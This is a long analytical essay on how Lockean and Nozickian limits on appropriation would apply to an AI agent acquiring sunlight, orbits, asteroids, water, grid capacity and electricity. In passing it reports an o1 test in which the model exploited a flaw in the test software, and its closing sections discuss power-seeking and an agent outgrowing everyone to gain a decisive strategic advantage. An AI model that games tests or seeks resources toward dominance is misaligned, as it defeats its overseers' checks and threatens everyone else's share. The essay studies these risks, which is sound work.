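The figure in the last row can't be right. It is about a two-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth receives, and a planet that got only that much would be cold enough to freeze the air. People need a warm planet with plants as well as electricity, so a sensible sufficiency line for people living on the Earth is close to the whole 1.7 × 10^17 watts.

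### Light that is not as good

Suppose the agent surrounds the Sun with a shell of collectors inside the Earth's orbit. The energy they use to run machinery or computers turns into heat, which they must radiate away to avoid melting. Once the shell reaches equilibrium, it emits about as many watts as the Sun does, so the Earth would receive about as much power as before. But the power would arrive as infrared, which plants can't use for photosynthesis. Every harvest would fail, even though the agent would have taken nothing from the Earth as measured in watts.

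A much smaller fleet of collectors could do harm if it sat between the Sun and the Earth. Blocking 1% of the Earth's sunlight would take about 1.7 × 10^15 watts, or one part in 220 billion of the Sun's output, and could noticeably cool the climate. The equal-share test alone would not prevent this. Four people's shares of the Sun's output add up to more than all the light that reaches the Earth, so four people who could choose which light to take could block all of it without exceeding their shares.

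The equal-share test therefore needs a prior rule that excludes Earth-bound sunlight from the division. English law has a similar rule on a small scale. Under the doctrine of ancient lights, someone whose window has had daylight for twenty years can usually stop a neighbour from building across it. Nozick's test does not need an extra rule, because people already use the sunlight that reaches the Earth and would be worse off without it.

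Sunlight also becomes a different kind of resource if someone wants the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* treats the Sun as a stock of raw material, because it holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years and the energy contained in a computer's mass limits how fast it can calculate. An agent that took the Sun apart to build computers would use up the source of sunlight, as a miner uses up ore.

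### Whether an agent would spare the light anyway

An agent that collected all of the Sun's light would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of it by leaving the Earth its sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the inference, which some people make, that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the agent with Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth $170 billion at the time. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth is $77.18, which he won't send to someone merely because he can afford it.

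People could not count on buying the light either. Salib and Goldstein use David Ricardo's theory of trade to argue that an AI better than people at everything might still hire them. Yudkowsky replies that Ricardo's arithmetic depends on the assumption that both parties continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them. Similarly, the agent would gain from trading with people only if they could turn the Earth's sunlight into something it valued more than what it could make from the same light.

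All this assumes an agent that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting one is commercial. If a company built an AI that wandered off into the woods with a small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that an agent with modest aims might still create an ambitious successor if that were the easiest way to meet them. He also describes a hacking test in which OpenAI's model o1 found that its target had failed to start, then used a flaw in the test software to start it and get the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which falls short of wanting all the sunlight. The commercial argument is stronger, but it better explains why companies would build ambitious agents than why none of those agents would care about us at all.

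Yudkowsky grants that an agent would keep humans alive if it cared about them. By his figures, a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body running. He claims that the size of the solar system does not make an agent want to provide that power. This claim is about an agent's motives, while the proviso is about what the agent is permitted to do. An agent might take light it has no right to, or leave light it was free to take. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody should rely on an agent's generosity, which makes a rule more important. An agent that treated the proviso as a side constraint would leave people the light even if it cared nothing for them, and it would lose very little by doing so. Whether anyone can build such an agent is a separate question, and Yudkowsky is pessimistic about using machine learning to instill even a concern for humanity.

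### Crowded orbits

The American rocket company SpaceX has applied to launch a million satellites carrying data centres, the first large attempt to run AI on sunlight in space. According to the CBS News article *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, SpaceX describes them in its application as a first step to a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star. The satellites need only a minute part of the Sun's output, and such a project would run short of safe room in orbit long before sunlight became scarce.

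About 17,000 satellites now operate in orbit, as TechRadar reports in *This will be a great asset to America and the world*. SpaceX's satellites would orbit at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. If a million of them were spread evenly through that region, each would have about 320,000 cubic kilometres, or a cube 68 kilometres on a side. A satellite at that height moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second, so it would cross its cube in only nine seconds.

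If satellites moved at random, close approaches would increase with the number of pairs. Adding a million satellites to 17,000 multiplies the number of satellites by about 60 and the number of pairs by about 3,600. The risk would increase much less than that, because operators can steer their satellites and a single operator can keep its own apart. Even so, each newcomer would have to avoid about 60 times as many satellites as operate today. Collisions would add fragments, which can stay in orbit for centuries at 1,000 kilometres. The first operator gets a fairly clear orbit, and its use of that orbit means later operators need more fuel and tracking and lose more satellites.

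Latecomers also depend on other operators answering their messages. In the Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026), Hoffman, a United Nations official, describes a Malaysian satellite that nearly hit a North Korean one, and says that the UN's space office can relay messages between governments that have no direct channel. According to WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026), a UN expert group with a mandate to 2028 is drafting one recommendation that every operator have a contact point, including round-the-clock channels, and another on sharing data about orbits. These recommendations would help prevent collisions but would not limit how many satellites one operator may have.

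### Queueing for radio

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, runs the nearest thing to a worldwide system for allocating orbits. Its constitution describes radio frequencies and their associated orbits as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access. In practice, most of the system is first come, first served. A government files the frequencies and orbits that an operator plans to use, the ITU publishes the filing, and governments that file later have to coordinate with the earlier ones to avoid interference. Once the ITU enters a network in its master register, newcomers have to protect it from interference.

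A filing gives priority before anything has flown, so it is more like the claim to Locke's hare than the claim to his acorns. This priority is valuable, and in June 2026 SpaceX's Starlink urged the European Commission to respect ITU priority filings for mobile satellite spectrum (de Selding, 2026).

The ITU reduces the advantage of being early by reserving for each country some frequencies and some positions in geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite stays over the same place. Each country can use them when it is ready. This is a limited version of equal shares. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of the ring above their territory, but other states did not accept the claim.

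The other feature is a deadline, generally seven years, for operators to start using what they filed for. A large constellation in low orbit must then have 10% of its satellites up within two more years, half within five and all within seven, or the operator has to scale down its entry. Like Locke's spoilage limit, the deadline stops operators from holding what they don't use. It restrains an operator that files for satellites it cannot build, but not an agent that can build them quickly.

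The ITU's powers concern radio interference, which matters less for data centres in orbit. In its reply to objectors, SpaceX (2026) wrote that its system would communicate almost entirely by laser, with radio only as a limited backup. The ITU's radio rules don't cover lasers. So the main international system for sharing orbits would govern the satellites' backup radio links, while national regulators would largely decide how many satellites to allow.

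### Who has applied

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' radio links and reviews plans to limit debris. *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that SpaceX applied for a million satellites on 30 January 2026 and that the FCC approved the application with conditions on 25 November. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040, or the approval lapses. These dates follow the ITU's intervals. The FCC accepted the company's debris plan for satellites below 600 kilometres, but SpaceX must file a final plan before placing any satellites higher.

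Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied on 19 March for up to 51,600 data-centre satellites between 500 and 1,800 kilometres up. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026), it asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines and the "processing round", in which the FCC considers competing applications together. If operators in the same round can't agree, the FCC by default splits the disputed spectrum equally between them. The waiver would therefore set aside one of the few existing rules that work like an equal-share test. Blue Origin was still waiting for a decision when the FCC approved SpaceX's plan, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

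The FCC received more than 1,500 public comments on SpaceX's plan. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse it. The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists collisions, failed disposal and casualties among the concerns about the plan. Some of the objectors are SpaceX's competitors. Amazon also argued that SpaceX couldn't build the whole constellation, in which case the crowding would never happen.

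SpaceX answered that it "seeks no exclusive use of any spectrum or orbital resources", which is a fair account of its request. The FCC (2026) described the main radio links in the application as unprotected, meaning that SpaceX could not complain of interference from others. But a million satellites leave less safe room for others whether or not SpaceX owns the orbits.

Under Nozick's test, SpaceX would have to make up any losses to people who already use the sky, such as astronomers whose images the satellites spoil and operators who have to manoeuvre more often to avoid collisions. It would also have to compensate latecomers for the extra cost of entering a crowded region, unless cheaper computing or another benefit from the satellites had already offset that cost.

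The equal-share test is harder to apply because nobody has settled how many satellites there is room for. If there were room for a million, an equal share for each of the 193 members of the United Nations would be about 5,200. SpaceX's plan would use every country's share, and Blue Origin's would use ten countries' shares. But the number that fits depends on how large the satellites are and how well operators track and steer them. That may be why the FCC asked another company about the size of its satellites, as SatNews reported in *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (2026). An agent that steered better than human operators would make more room for everyone, though other operators might then have to rely on it to avoid their satellites.

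The sufficiency test might allow a single operator to fill the region, as long as everyone could still get the weather forecasts, navigation and communications they need.

### Owning the ore but not the ground

The basic law on taking things in space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which more than a hundred states belong. Article I requires that space be used for the benefit of all countries, and allows states to explore and use it and to visit every part of a celestial body. Article II forbids national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Most space lawyers think a company can't claim land on the Moon either, since a state would have to recognise and enforce its title. Some people have argued that it can, because Article II mentions only national appropriation. Article VI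 requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, but it is unclear which state would supervise an agent with no owner.

Neither article settles whether a miner owns ore it has dug out. The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further than either, as its Article 11 makes the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind. The agreement also covers every other body in the solar system except the Earth. It rules out property in the surface, the subsurface and resources "in place", and commits its parties to set up an international regime to govern mining and share the benefits equitably once mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states are parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

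Under the United States' Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, an American citizen or company that recovers a resource from an asteroid or elsewhere in space may own, use and sell it, subject to the country's international obligations. The Act also disclaims American sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil also have laws on space resources. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020 and many more have joined since, affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. However, the National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025) records that some delegations to the UN's space committee called such national laws incompatible with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

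Locke's farmer owned the plot he tilled and could keep others off it after the harvest. Under the American Act, a mining company owns what it extracts but not the ground it mines. Its position is closer to that of Locke's master, who owns the turf his servant cuts while the land remains common. The Outer Space Treaty keeps the ground open, much as the law did with an English parish common.

This resolves some of the doubts about how far a claim extends. An agent with craft flying towards a thousand asteroids owns none of them, even if the hare rule would imply otherwise. It also doesn't come to own an asteroid by scratching it and leaving a beacon. A rival may land the next day and dig beside the agent's machines, as long as it does not harmfully interfere with them.

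That last condition could restore some of the exclusive control that Article II prohibits. The Artemis Accords provide for "safety zones", areas around an operation in which others are expected to give notice and coordinate. The zones are supposed to be temporary and to respect free access, but if machines stay on a site for fifty years, a zone around them may effectively keep others out.

Mining can also use up the ground, which tilling a field does not. If an agent mined the whole of a small asteroid, everyone else would keep their right of access, but there would be nothing left to use. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't limit how much ore each party can take, whereas English commons often had a "stint", a limit on how many animals each commoner could graze.

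### Rules still in draft

A United Nations working group is trying to agree principles for mining in space. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by its chair and vice-chair (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), repeats the ban on national appropriation and calls for free access to all areas of celestial bodies. It also recommends that states give "due regard" to the interests of countries that can't yet take part but may wish to later. This would give latecomers some recognition, but due regard might require only consultation, after which the first mover could still take everything.

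Two proposals matter more for the proviso, but the group had not reached a common understanding on them by October 2025. Space Renaissance International, an observer at the UN's space committee, reproduces both in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). One would confirm that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. The other would have states avoid depleting an area's resources or destroying the body that contains them, which is the closest the drafts come to a stint. The organization supports both and defends the second as a protection for people who come later. It wants states to deal with depletion through consultation, and opposes an international authority with power over mining.

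The July 2025 draft also contains disputed wording that would exclude satellite orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy from the definition of space resources. If that wording stays, the principles, which are only recommendations, will cover the metal in an asteroid but not the sunlight or orbits that an agent might want first.

In April 2026, Freeland told the UN's legal subcommittee on space that the group would circulate a consolidated draft by early September and hold up to six more meetings from 24 September, aiming for consensus by 2027. The United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, shows that the subcommittee approved his report. Under the work plan in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the General Assembly could then adopt the principles. Agreement may be difficult. China's position, published in October 2026 in Xinhua's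 *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance*, calls for equitable access for all states and describes existing space law as increasingly lagging behind.

### Can space run out?

Makovi argued that the proviso is superfluous where a thing is plentiful, and space seems to be the best example. The asteroid belt alone has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^18 tonnes, or nearly 300 million tonnes for every person alive, so it might seem pointless to worry about leaving enough for others.

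But much of the total will be unusable for a long time, and the good places are few. Hoffman, the UN official in the Daily Tribune, says that the Moon is smaller than many people assume and that the areas where states plan to work are limited in size. The Moon's axis is almost upright, so near its poles some crater floors never see the Sun and may hold ice, while some nearby ridges are sunlit for most of the year. A base would ideally be near both, but few places allow this. The orbits that suit a data centre, those in nearly constant sunlight, are also only a small part of the space around the Earth.

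The number of asteroids left may be a poor measure of whether an agent has left as good for others. Suppose there are 5,000 asteroids, each with metal worth 100. Ten are so easy to reach that mining one costs 40, another ninety cost 95 each, and the rest cost more than their metal is worth. The agent takes the ten easy ones, making a profit of 600, and leaves 4,990. The next ninety would yield a total profit of 450. The agent has taken 0.2% of the asteroids but 57% of the available profit, so what remains is not as good.

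Cheaper rockets might bring the other 4,900 asteroids within reach, since better technology has often turned poor sites into good ones. But this helps latecomers only if they get the technology before the agent takes those asteroids too.

Growth can also exhaust a very large stock. Suppose an agent begins with collectors that yield one gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, and doubles them every year. In the 26th year it passes the equal share of 4.7 × 10^16 watts. After 48 years it uses less than a thousandth of the Sun's output, but after 58 years it uses three-quarters and there is not enough left for another doubling. One tonne of machinery that doubled every year would weigh about as much as the asteroid belt after 61 years.

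No real machine could keep doubling this smoothly. Journeys between asteroids take months or years, and some material would run short before the others. If the collectors doubled only every thirty years, about the pace of ordinary economic growth, they would take more than 1,700 years to reach three-quarters of the Sun's output. Slower doubling delays the shortage but doesn't make it more gradual, because the agent still takes most of the stock in the last two doublings.

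The tests would therefore start to restrain the agent at very different times. If its holdings doubled every year, the equal-share test would stop it in the 26th year, when it held about one eight-billionth of the Sun's output and everyone else could still have as much. If nobody else had learned to build collectors, Nozick's test would not stop it until the 59th year, when the only light left to take was on its way to the Earth.

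## Land, water, electricity and compute on Earth

An agent in space could grow for decades on unowned resources, but on Earth it would have to buy or rent nearly everything. The proviso limits only how people come to own what was unowned, so it applies to each resource on Earth only where some part of that resource is still unowned.

### What is left to take

Compute, the capacity to run calculations, comes mostly from manufactured goods. Engineers design the chips, a factory makes them, and the agent's principal buys them or rents time on them. A company that bought every advanced chip made in a year would take nothing from the common stock of unowned resources. The proviso applies to compute only where a factory or data centre uses natural resources such as copper or water, or needs a permission that officials grant on a first-come, first-served basis.

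In parts of the United States where the air is already clean, federal law lets pollution rise by only a fixed amount. Regulators generally allocate that amount to plants in the order they apply, until it is used up. A data centre that burns gas for its own power could leave none of it for the next one.

Almost all land has a private owner or is claimed by a state. Bir Tawil, about 2,000 square kilometres of desert between Egypt and Sudan, is a rare exception because each government draws the border so that the area falls to the other. Nomads use it, though, so taking land there could still make somebody worse off. Part of West Antarctica is also unclaimed, but the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bars new claims. The United States ended homesteading, which gave public land to settlers, in 1976, except in Alaska, where it ended in 1986.

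The United States still gives away minerals. Under the Mining Law of 1872, a citizen or an American company that finds a valuable deposit of copper, lithium or gold on open federal land may stake a claim and mine it without paying a federal royalty. One claim to a vein of ore covers at most about eight hectares, but the law doesn't limit how many claims a company may hold. Ten thousand such claims would cover more than 800 square kilometres. A prospecting agent would have to find the deposits and pay a yearly fee on each claim, but neither requirement depends on how much it leaves for others.

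### First in time on western rivers

Most of the western United States allocates river water by prior appropriation, which gives the water to whoever started using it first. *Constitutional Protections of Property Interests in Western Water* (Huffman, Lund and Scoones, 2019) traces the rule to the customs of miners, who got title to a claim by discovering it and kept it only by working it. Similarly, the first person to divert water and put it to a "beneficial use" acquired a right to the amount diverted.

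Suppose a farmer has had a right to 50 units of water a year since 1880, a town has had a right to 30 since 1920, and a data centre gets a right to 20 in 2026. When the river carries 100 units, all three get their full amounts. In a dry year with only 60, the farmer still gets 50, the town gets 10 and the data centre gets nothing, regardless of what each one needs.

The beneficial use requirement resembles Locke's spoilage limit. Waste doesn't count as beneficial use, and in many states a holder who leaves a right unused for about five years can lose it. But the system doesn't require anyone to leave enough for others. That did limited harm when each user was a farmer with a few fields. Cooling computers is also a beneficial use, so an agent with enough computers could use a whole river without wasting any of it.

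The law does protect latecomers when an earlier user sells. If half of the farmer's 50 units seep back into the river above the town's intake, and the town has come to rely on that water, the farmer can generally sell the data centre only the 25 units his crops consume. This rule resembles Nozick's test, except that the baseline is the river as the town found it rather than a river open to all.

Farmers and towns claimed most western rivers long ago, so a data centre that needs water in dry years usually has to buy an old right. On the rent test, the complaint would be partly against the farmer who sells the right, because he may get a fortune for water that nobody made.

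Groundwater can be much easier to take. In 1904 the Texas Supreme Court ruled against a man whose household well had run dry after a railway company dug a bigger one nearby and pumped 25,000 gallons a day. Texas still broadly follows that ruling, although local groundwater districts can restrict pumping. The railway's taking would fail Nozick's test unless the company compensated its neighbour, because he had been using the water and could no longer get it.

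### Water left in the stream

The beneficial-use rule long made it hard to claim water in order to leave it in the river. An angling club that wanted a full river, for example, could not own the water without taking it out. *Instream Flows*, a Cato Institute paper, quotes a court that found it "utterly inconceivable" that anyone could validly appropriate water for a use that would belong equally to everybody.

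Western states have since loosened the rule. In Oregon, a conservation group can buy a farmer's water right and have the state hold it as a right to keep water in the stream, and the right keeps its original date. The water from an 1880 right then stays in the river even in a drought, ahead of the town and the data centre. Van der Vossen (2021), in *Property, the environment, and the Lockean Proviso*, uses instream rights of this general kind to argue that property and the environment are not opposed. He thinks people misread Locke when they cite the proviso as a reason to limit private property to protect nature.

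The case is a useful correction to Locke's remarks about waste. If only diverting or cultivating a resource can create a title to it, the law favours whoever wants to use it up, and a very productive agent will usually have more uses for it than anyone else. Instream rights let people who want a river left alone compete with people who want to drain it. They also partly answer Kramer's objection about the rhinoceroses, since somebody who values the whole stock can try to acquire part of it and protect it.

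But the conservation group has to find the money to outbid the data centre. If it applies for a new right instead, that right will have a 2026 priority date and supply no water in a dry year. A company could also claim water for the fish when its real aim was to keep rivals from building nearby. Colorado addresses this by letting only a state board hold instream rights, which makes such hoarding harder but also keeps private groups from holding them.

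### Holding a place in the queue

A large data centre can't connect to the grid until the grid operator has checked that there is enough capacity. Utilities build and own the wires, so grid capacity isn't a natural resource. But unreserved capacity is open to any customer who applies, and giving it to one applicant can leave less for the next. Early applicants may therefore hold capacity they never use while a factory or hospital waits.

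The largest example is in Texas. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that requests to connect to ERCOT's grid, which covers most of the state, had reached 474 gigawatts by late July, about 90% of it for data centres. ERCOT's record demand is 91 gigawatts. Much of the requested load will never be connected. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* quotes the chair of the state's utility commission as saying in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

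A 2025 Texas law is meant to reduce the number of requests in the queue. Anyone who wants to connect 75 megawatts or more has to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, show control of a site and commit money before ERCOT studies the project. For the first joint study, known as Batch Zero, applicants had to post $50,000 per megawatt. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes a draft rule that would return only 20% of the remaining security to a project that withdraws.

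Suppose an agent applies for 20 gigawatts across forty sites but means to build only 2. It posts $1 billion. When it drops the other 18 gigawatts, it loses $720 million of the $900 million it posted for them. This would deter most speculators, but it might not deter a company that valued two or three years without a rival in Texas at more than $720 million. The loss is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars it already costs to build and equip one gigawatt of AI data centre.

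On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. ERCOT responded by pausing Batch Zero. It also paused approvals that let data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power. On 21 September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. Permitting had resumed by 16 November, but National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections.

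In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 of the projects that had applied, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and 158, totalling 127.9 gigawatts, in a second tier. It excluded 373, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, from Batch Zero. ERCOT's audit is due by 10 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects in the audit answered its questions, but that by 3 December only six of more than 400 had indicated they were open to publishing their answers. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres.

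The commission's staff have also proposed a standard contract for large customers. According to National Law Review, customers would pay a minimum bill based on the power they had contracted for, and ERCOT could reallocate their transmission capacity in specified circumstances. The minimum bill would make hoarding expensive, because customers would pay for capacity they kept from others.

Federal regulators face the same problem elsewhere. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large customers. National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026) lists speculative and duplicate requests among the commission's concerns. One of the six, PJM, serves Washington, D.C., and all or part of thirteen states. It had proposed a "bring your own new capacity" rule and a plan to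 cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation.

This comes close to Locke's proviso, since a newcomer that adds as much power as it uses leaves as much for everyone else. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads on 9 October, on the grounds that its provisions for cutting power intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

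### When buying raises the price

An agent will buy most of what it gets on Earth, and its purchases can hurt people who have no part in them. Suppose a hundred households each buy 10 units of electricity at a price of 1 per unit. If demand from a new data centre raises the price to 2, each household has to pay 20 for the same amount or use less.

Nozick doesn't count this sort of loss as a violation. He exempts a taker whose product wins customers from a rival, and the exemption also covers a buyer who outbids other buyers, since neither stops people from using something they were free to use. A baker has no right to his customers' money, and the households had no right to go on buying power at a price of 1. If losing out to competitors violated people's rights, nobody could open a second bakery that took customers from the first. Nozick makes a similar point in a later chapter, where he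 denies that a man can complain of unfairness when a woman prefers a cleverer and better-looking suitor.

A price rise like this hurts households that can't pay the bill, even if it only moves money from one party to another. Economists often describe it as such a transfer, because the power company gains the extra 1,000 that households pay if they keep buying as much electricity.

The baseline also makes it hard for electricity customers to complain. If coal, gas and rivers had stayed open to common use, there would probably be no grid, so even customers who pay 2 are better off than they would have been. Water is different, since people could drink from the river before anyone owned it. If a company bought up every right on a river and priced the residents out, what Nozick calls the proviso's "historical shadow" would limit its title. The company would have to supply the residents on terms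 that left them no worse off than an open river would.

The sufficiency test applies whether the harm came from a taking or a purchase, because the standard is whether the whole practice of property leaves everyone enough to live on independently. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month at 18.2 cents each pays about $1,970 a year, which is 13% of an income of $15,000. If the price doubled, the share would be 26%, and the family might have to choose between heating and food. The practice of property would then fail the test, even if every sale had been voluntary.

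The data centre could stay if the state topped up the family's income, or if the utility sold every home a basic amount of power or water cheaply and charged large users more. The test requires a remedy of this kind but doesn't determine who should pay for it.

### What data centres have done to electricity prices

American electricity has become more expensive, but national figures don't show how much of the increase is due to data centres. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts the average residential price at 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and 17.2 cents in 2025, and forecasts 18.2 cents for 2026 and 18.7 cents for 2027. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (December 2025) attributes growth in generation mainly to large customers, including data centres, but their demand doesn't necessarily explain the higher prices.

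In November 2025, electricity prices across the United States were 6.8% higher than a year before, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The increase was 25.9% in Washington, D.C., 20.3% in Pennsylvania and 18.6% in Ohio, all of which are in PJM's region, where there are many data centres. But the benchmark price of natural gas had also risen by 88.5%, so data centres don't explain the whole increase.

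The best evidence comes from PJM's capacity market, in which the operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. In this kind of auction, extra demand raises the price for everybody. If 100 gigawatts of demand would clear at a price of 50 and another 10 gigawatts raise the price to 100, the original customers pay twice as much for the same capacity.

The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction, and for $29.4 billion, or 46.2%, of the total over four auctions. Wholesale costs for the first half of each year were as follows, in dollars per megawatt-hour.

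| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 49.21 | 72.68 |
| Capacity | 6.39 | 19.61 |
| Transmission | 18.82 | 19.88 |
| Other | 1.73 | 2.32 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 76.16 | 114.50 |

Monitoring Analytics calculates that without data centres' effect on the capacity market, the 2026 total would have been $103.40, or about $11 less. Even if all of that $11 were new since 2025, it would account for less than a third of the $38 increase. Energy costs account for more of the increase, and they were far higher in January than in any later month, which doesn't look like the effect of data centres, since they run all year.

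The estimate leaves out any effect data centres had on energy and transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026) notes, so it may understate their total effect. But it includes data centres that have been running for years and many that do no AI work. If utilities passed the whole $11 on, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more. Retail bills don't follow wholesale prices that closely, and large customers can also lower bills by sharing the cost of wires already built.

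Speculative projects can take other people's places in the queue, and customers may also pay for data centres that haven't been built. Utility Dive reports that in PJM's December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres came from ones not yet built.

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, argues that constraints outside the market are slowing construction of the new power plants that high prices should eventually attract. PJM expects peak demand to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 by 2036. Monitoring Analytics proposes that data centres buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that they pay for it themselves. This would directly address the harm done through capacity prices, without anyone having to decide whether a data centre had taken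 something from the common.

### Where a seller makes the difference

On Earth, the proviso applies most clearly where an agent can acquire a resource without buying it from someone. Examples are mining claims on public land, new water rights, water pumped from a shared aquifer and the last of the added pollution that clean-air rules allow in an area. The proviso also gives regulators a good reason not to let early applicants hold grid capacity they don't use, although the wires have owners and regulators set the terms of access.

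When an agent buys resources from a seller, Nozick's version of the proviso mostly leaves the limits to competition law, utility rates and taxes. An agent could therefore buy every chip on the market and double a town's electricity bills without violating it. Its main use here is to stop an owner from cutting people off from something they could once have used freely, such as the only river in a valley. The sufficiency test also covers people who can't afford what they need, but it applies to the property system as a whole and sets no limit on what one buyer may take.

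## Taking first as a path to dominance

On Earth, an agent usually has to buy resources from owners, who can refuse to sell. Beyond Earth, where resources are unowned, it can keep taking them until none are left within its reach. It might in this way gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, without ever stealing anything or attacking anyone.

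### Why an agent would want the asteroids

Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. Extra computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. The sooner the robot gets these resources, the longer it can use them and keep others from using them. Since most resources lie in space, Omohundro expects such agents to explore it and try to reach each region first. He calls these tendencies "drives" and thinks an agent will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

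The chess robot would also rob banks and break into computers. If it obeyed a rule against theft, it would leave the banks alone, but it would have as much use for resources as before. Unclaimed asteroids would be one of the largest supplies still open to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model this argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent assigns resources to regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent gives each region's final state a value and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible final state of that region the same value.

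Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan in one region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything it uses and yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later produce more than that. Suppose the agent can reach a total of 10 without drawing on a region it is indifferent to, and 14 with the extra resources from a cheap lunch there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then draws on that region. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region a little. If the worst damage it could do there would lower its total by 3, it still ends up with at least 11 instead of 10.

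They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it scores a point for every 1 in a region it cares about. If it cares about a region of ten 0s and has no other source of energy, it has to burn five of them to turn the other five into 1s, and scores 5. If it can also use ten bits in a region it doesn't care about, it burns those instead and scores 10.

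The model doesn't mark any region as property, so the agent strips inhabited land as readily as empty rock. A rule against theft would remove some of the plans it can choose from. But if another ten bits lie in a region that nobody owns, the agent can burn those instead and still score 10, so the rule changes only where it takes resources from.

Even if resources would help an agent, it may not pursue them without limit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals could have similar scruples. But scruples about robbery don't cover unowned resources, and someone who would never rob a bank might happily stake a claim to a gold seam. Thorstad also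 remarks that most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. This point is harder to answer, since an agent with the same attitude might stop taking resources long before any rule required it to.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on specific assumptions about regions and how resources grow. In his own, more general model, an agent with randomly chosen goals tends to prefer power, but it is often unclear which of two options gives it more. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants a better chance of the few good ones. Tarsney concludes that the argument may be of little use for predicting the behavior of agents with many rivals, and of more use for an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power. An agent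 with a ten-year lead in mining asteroids might have such a chance.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson, who studies the economic effects of AI, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, whether a country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without aggression or breaking any international norm. He first considers growth that requires no new territory.

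In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. AI that could do all human work might alter this, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. The bigger economy would then grow faster. If the growth rate is proportional to output, then output at time t is

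Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

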